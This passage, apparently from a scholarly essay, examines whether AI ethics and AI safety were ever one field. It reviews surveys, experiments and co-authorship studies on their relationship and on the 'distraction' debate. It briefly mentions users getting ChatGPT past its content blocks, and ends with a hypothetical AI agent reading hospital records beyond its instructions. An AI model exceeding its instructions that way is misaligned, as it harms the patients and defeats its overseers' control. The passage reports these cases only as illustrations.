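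The use of the word "ethics" in both AI ethics and AI safety is even weaker evidence that they were once one field. When Google was negotiating to buy the AI company DeepMind in 2013, DeepMind's founders insisted on an ethics board. Asaro notes that its only publicly known member was Bostrom, and infers that the board dealt mainly with advanced AI. He finds this ironic because Google's business was using people's data to target advertising.

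### One community, or two

The fullest contemporary account of the relationship between the two contains evidence both for and against Bender's claim. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) describe a growing community working to make AI safe and beneficial, which they call "AI ethics and society" and which covers everything from biased algorithms to superintelligence. But they also quote a 2019 article by Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, "Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI", which describes "two seemingly separate communities of researchers and technologists". One worked on immediate problems and the other on more distant and uncertain ones.

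Prunkl and Whittlestone's main complaint is that "near-term" and "long-term" run four questions together:

- **Capabilities:** does the research concern present systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** does it look at immediate effects on society or at effects far in the future?
- **Certainty:** are the problems well understood or speculative?
- **Extremity:** does it consider harms of every size or mainly the very largest?

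Researchers can combine a focus on present or advanced systems with a focus on immediate or long-term effects in many ways. A present-day system might have a long-term effect, for example, by entrenching an injustice so deeply that later generations cannot undo it. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would overlook such cases if everyone had to join one camp or the other. When they plotted some institutions by capabilities and impacts, AI Now fell in the corner for current systems and immediate effects. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI concentrated on the long-term effects of both present and advanced systems. Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence covered much more of the plot.

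Prunkl and Whittlestone also thought the talk of camps made people argue badly. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni had replied to Bostrom with a survey showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's argument never assumed superhuman AI was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the real disagreement was over how important and feasible it was to work on the problem already.

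They saw differences in values and expectations behind such disputes. Someone who thinks society should help the worst off first is likely to prioritize fairness and social justice, whatever they think of speculative risks. Someone who expects sudden leaps in capability will find preparing for advanced AI more urgent. They suggested that these differences may help explain "why the AI E&S community has divided in certain ways".

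That sentence is the closest this literature comes to the schism framing, which Bender objected to three years later, but it is weak historical evidence. Prunkl and Whittlestone don't say when the community was whole or name anyone who left one part of it for another. They define it by its subject matter, so anyone who studies AI's effects on humanity is a member, even if they have never met the others. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a similar move that starts from the definition of AI safety. If AI safety means any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, then "Gender Shades" was AI safety research all along. Such definitions may help people cooperate, but they aren't evidence of who worked with whom.

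The authors' institutions and research interests also matter. Prunkl worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded, Whittlestone at the Cambridge centre, and Belfield at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed their own research between the extremes, on the longer-term effects of current or somewhat better systems. Someone working in that middle area would naturally see a continuous field. All three presented these papers at the 2020 AIES conference, which *Studying People to Study AI* classes with FAccT as an ethics-focused venue. So the two lines of work did meet regularly in at least one venue.

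### The institutions AI safety built for itself

Most people entered AI safety by another route. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a typical career in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). A computer science student who worries about the ethics of the technology joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, and finds online forums about AI and the future of humanity. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. The student can follow this path without meeting anyone who studies discrimination or labour.

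Ahmed and colleagues date the community to the early 2000s and describe four things that sustain it: forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights another of their findings, the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation, which tends to make any group harder for outsiders to enter. Sympathetic donors funded the community. The largest burst of funding that Ahmed and colleagues describe came after 2020, when cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund gave out grants in 2022. His exchange then went bankrupt, but the community continued.

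Ahmed and her colleagues also use the term "epistemic community", but only for AI safety. It fits better there than in Belfield's paper because they can point to shared reading, forums and careers. They call AI ethics a "parallel" community and mostly leave it aside, so their study doesn't directly test how often the two mixed. Ahmed had also worked at AI Now, as Princeton CITP's notice of her talk on the project mentions, and was looking at AI safety from outside. But an insider would still have to account for the same separate forums and career advice.

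On this evidence, the two groups had only occasional contact before 2020, though a few people in the middle had closer ties to both. A shared field would normally train and hire people together, but the safety community had built its own means of doing both. There was also very little time for the two to unite. The first fairness workshop met in December 2014, and "Concrete Problems" appeared in 2016. That same year, as Prunkl and Whittlestone document, Kate Crawford, who later co-founded AI Now, was already calling fears of superintelligence a distraction from AI's real problems. A united field that later split would have had to exist within those two years, or else in machine ethics, where few people were studying the harms Bender had in mind.

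## How the relation between ethics and safety was debated and measured, 2023 to 2026

In November 2022 the quantum computing expert Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI, gave a talk in Texas. He admitted that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström opens his 2024 essay with this story. The idea of a single divided field could arise in this way without any historical basis, since an outsider who meets both names at once can easily assume that they belong together.

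After Bender's post, writers mostly debated the present. They asked whether there were two camps, and whether attention to extinction took away from work on everyday injustice. A few researchers began to count papers and co-authors.

### Two answers to the two-camp picture

Bristow and colleagues call the division into two camps a "false binary" but accept that there are real differences behind it. The deepest may be about how likely someone is to build AI agents nobody can control. Like Prunkl and Whittlestone, they also see a difference in values, with safety research tending to prioritize the greatest number of people and ethics research tending to prioritize the worst off. But many people hold combinations of views that fit neither camp, for example on whether generative AI is a major advance or whether open-source models are dangerous. The debate also includes security professionals,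 open-source developers, regulators and "accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster.

Their practical worry comes from research on political conflict. When opinions on many questions line up with membership of one of two groups, people stereotype each other more easily and quarrels tend to escalate. They propose five ways to prevent this:

- institutions that make different teams responsible for different concerns
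- joint projects, such as open letters against non-consensual deepfakes
- empirical tests of disputed claims, including the claim that the camps compete for resources
- "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side or criticise their own
- citizens' assemblies and similar processes, so that no single community decides

Bender argues that AI ethics and AI safety were never one field that split, but she still assumes that they are two fairly distinct groups. Bristow and colleagues dispute that there are only two. If they are right, her thesis needs some qualification.

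Häggström keeps the two camps, ethics and safety, and adds the accelerationists as a third. He notes that people have proposed every possible alliance of two against one. In a public debate in June 2023, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell argued together against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark over whether existential risk from AI is real. Torres puts safety and accelerationism on the same side. Häggström prefers to see ethics and safety as "natural allies", a phrase Wallach had used a year earlier.

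He takes his main argument for the alliance from the blogger Scott Alexander. Within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to produce racist slurs and drug recipes that OpenAI had tried to block. Alexander argued that people who want less racist AI and people who fear that AI will kill them both need companies to be able to control their systems. This is a good argument about slurs, which OpenAI also didn't want, but it doesn't help with a fraud-detection program that does exactly what a welfare agency asks and treats claimants unjustly. Much of AI ethics is about cases like that.

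Häggström found that calls for the other side to step back come "overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp", though he had expected each camp to accuse the other of stealing attention. He bases this on reading and conversation rather than a count, and his own sympathies lie with safety. Bristow and colleagues record a different kind of hostility from the safety side, which included dismissing ethics researchers' concerns as "pet issues". A well-funded group also has less reason to ask others to step back. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research.

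### Does fear of extinction distract from present harms?

The distraction argument holds that legislators' time, newspaper space, donors' money and researchers' careers are limited, so whatever goes to extinction risk is unavailable for work on discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation. Roytburg and Miller highlight its complaint about justice, which is that marginalised people, who suffer most from existing systems, have to wait for relief until a speculative danger has passed. Meredith Whittaker called existential risk a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". The editors of *Nature* wrote in June 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", and *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes that line in a reply to them.

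The argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's other harms works only if the total amount of attention is fixed, as Häggström points out. If a newspaper runs ten stories a month on the dangers of AI and the number about extinction rises from two to six, the number about other harms falls from eight to four. But if concern about extinction leads the editor to run twenty stories, and six are still about extinction, fourteen are about other harms. Which of these happens is an empirical question.

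Häggström discusses two early attempts to test whether talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from work on present harms. In one, Erich Grunewald compared indicators such as web searches, policy and funding before and after the open letters of spring 2023, and found that AI ethics had gained substantially by the end of the year. This counts against the most pessimistic version of the argument, in which work on present harms declines immediately. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had raised interest in almost everything to do with AI, so ethics might have gained even more without the talk of extinction.

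The other attempt was a small survey experiment by Friedrich, whose summary, *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI*, reports 82 respondents. BlueDot Impact's *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals?* describes them as students. Those who answered questions about AI safety first expressed more support for policies against AI bias. The reverse order had no significant effect. Concern about the two subjects was modestly correlated (0.28). With so few respondents, these results are at most suggestive.

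Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran a much larger test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They cite Bender and Hanna's essay as a source of the distraction claim. Their three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, included 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

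If the distraction argument holds for public opinion, headlines about extinction should lower people's ratings of immediate harms. The table below shows the effects. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this strong if the headlines made no difference, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
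|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results suggests distraction, and it narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where participants in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The extinction headlines did make AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, so participants had evidently absorbed them.

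Hoes and Gilardi's experiments make it hard to believe that frightening headlines stop ordinary people from caring about bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in concluding from them that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, whereas Bender and Hanna wrote about the attention of regulators. Participants could also rate every danger highly, but a legislature with limited time or a foundation with a fixed budget cannot give every danger high priority. Whether money and legislative time moved from one set of problems to the other remains open. AlgorithmWatch's figure does not settle it, because donors who fear extinction might never have paid for research on discrimination.

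### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to measure the distance between AI ethics and AI safety researchers. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers that were not about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

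A paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by all the keywords it matches. A paper that matches three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. A score of 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. By this measure, 2,874 papers were safety, 2,959 were ethics and only 609 were mixed.

They scored authors in the same way, by combining each author's papers. They then took the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked those who had written together. Homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group, was 83.1 per cent, but 51 per cent of these authors were mixed. One reason is that a researcher with nineteen safety papers counts as mixed if the twentieth contains a single ethics keyword.

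Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they treated mixed authors when calculating the 83.1 per cent. They report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' links stay within safety and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' links stay within ethics. If there are 100 links between the two groups, safety has about 277 internal links and ethics about 214, so 491 of 591 links are internal, or 83.1 per cent. The match suggests that the calculation used only two groups, and that Roytburg and Miller either excluded mixed authors' links or assigned each mixed author to one group. If they excluded the links, the headline figure leaves out half of the authors, and the half most likely to connect the fields.

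Researchers still seem to prefer their own group, since only about half of the links in this calculation would be internal if the two groups mixed freely. Some of the other evidence for a deep divide is weaker. Chains of up to five co-authorship links connect 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. But such chains connect only 15 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be connected in this way to a given safety researcher than to another given ethics researcher.

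They also stress that 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields pass through the best-connected 1 per cent of authors, and they take this as a sign of fragility. When the labels are shuffled, the figure is still 52.9 per cent, so most of this dependence on a few authors comes from the general shape of the network rather than from the division between ethics and safety.

The keywords are also a weak point, because "explainability", "testing" and "validation" count as safety terms, though a fairness paper might well use all of them. On 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the keywords matched about 91 per cent of safety papers and 80 per cent of ethics papers, but with false-positive rates of 41 and 56 per cent. The language model then removed many irrelevant papers, but each remaining paper's group still depended on the keywords. The study also excludes preprints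 and forum posts, where much safety research first appears.

### Whether papers take up the other field

Researchers who never write together may still read each other's work, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the content of papers, 3,555 of them in the revised version of their study. For ethics, they used the proceedings of AIES and FAccT, starting with each conference's first meeting in 2018. Safety had no equivalent conference, so they combined an earlier collection of papers with the output of 35 organisations and some individual researchers. Some of the safety papers were written before 2018.

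A language model scored each paper on engagement, meaning how directly it deals with the tensions between the fields, and on integration, meaning how far it brings them together. The two scores give four modes:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement | Compartmentalised coexistence, where each side keeps its own agenda |
| **High engagement** | Radical confrontation, which aims to discredit the other side | Critical bridging, which looks for common ground without hiding disagreement |

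The result was 95.4 per cent disengagement. This is weaker evidence of hostility than it sounds, because the category includes papers that mention the other field in passing, and someone writing about robots in unfamiliar terrain has no particular reason to discuss welfare fraud. Without a similar count for other neighbouring fields, it is hard to know whether the figure is unusual.

Radical confrontation was very rare, appearing in 26 ethics papers (1.48 per cent) and six safety papers (0.34 per cent). This fits Häggström's impression that ethics researchers do more of the attacking, but little of the quarrel reached the research literature. It took place mostly in open letters, interviews and social media posts, which the study does not cover. Critical bridging was nearly twice as common as confrontation, appearing in 38 safety papers and 21 ethics papers.

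To check the model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared its scores with human scores for 272 papers. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration, where 1 is perfect agreement. These figures are respectable, but agreement had risen after the researchers read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the check was not fully independent. There were also only six confrontational safety papers, so a few wrong labels would change the comparison considerably.

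Neither study can settle whether AI ethics and AI safety were ever one field. Roytburg and Miller's data begin in 2020, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh can compare the fields only from 2018. The fields would show little contact after those dates whether they had always been separate or had split a few years earlier.

Change over time is better evidence of whether the fields split. Roytburg and Miller describe a "growing" schism, but their homophily figure pools all six years, so it cannot show growth. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared titles and abstracts year by year and found the two literatures becoming more alike, mainly because safety papers were moving towards ethics. If the fields had been splitting after 2018, their literatures should have become less alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may recently have made all scientific prose more uniform, which would account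 for some of the convergence.

### One word and several institutions

Officials were meanwhile using "AI safety" as a name for both subjects. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, reported that the mandate of the new US AI Safety Institute covered subjects from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. He added that people who worked on algorithmic bias and surveillance had until recently "viewed themselves as working in entirely separate fields" from the small group who used "AI safety" for catastrophic risks. His account is among the closest by a journalist to Bender's own view that the two were never one field.

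Yudkowsky told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and making sure that banks' AI gives fair loans are different projects and need different names. He suspected bias researchers of broadening the term "AI safety" to end work on preventing extinction. Alondra Nelson replied that the broad meaning was the original one. She said that academic researchers and then technology companies' trust and safety teams had defined the problem broadly, and that the British government's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it to technical questions about future systems.

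Nelson's history poses a difficulty for Bender's argument, although the two share many concerns. If safety research had always covered both kinds of harm, people worried about extinction could look like a faction that had narrowed a shared subject. But Nelson was describing how researchers and companies had used the word "safety", and she did not include Yudkowsky's circle among them.

In 2025 the British government dropped the disputed word "safety" from the name of its AI institute, which became the AI Security Institute. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still count it among the organisations that do safety research.

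Roytburg and Miller praise the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI as "an inaugural act of unification". The word "inaugural" suggests that the two fields had not been united before, as Bender argues. Roytburg and Miller also point out that the association's call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. *Studying People to Study AI* reports a survey of 93 specialists and interviews with 17, mostly recruited through the association's 2026 conference. Technical researchers placed less value on studies with human participants than others did, and worked across disciplines less often. People who attend such a conference are probably more open to the other side than most, so the gap may well be wider elsewhere.

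Some problems need both kinds of expertise because a remedy for one harm can cause another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote an earlier finding that methods for reducing toxic language in AI systems can bias those systems against marginalised groups. Other failures concern both fields directly. If an AI agent accessed a hospital's records during an unrelated task, an ethics researcher would ask what the patients had lost, who was responsible and how they could get redress. A safety researcher would ask why the agent had gone beyond its instructions and why nobody had stopped it. Compensating the patients would not make the next agent easier to control, and an obedient agent could still pass their records to an insurer if its owner told it to.
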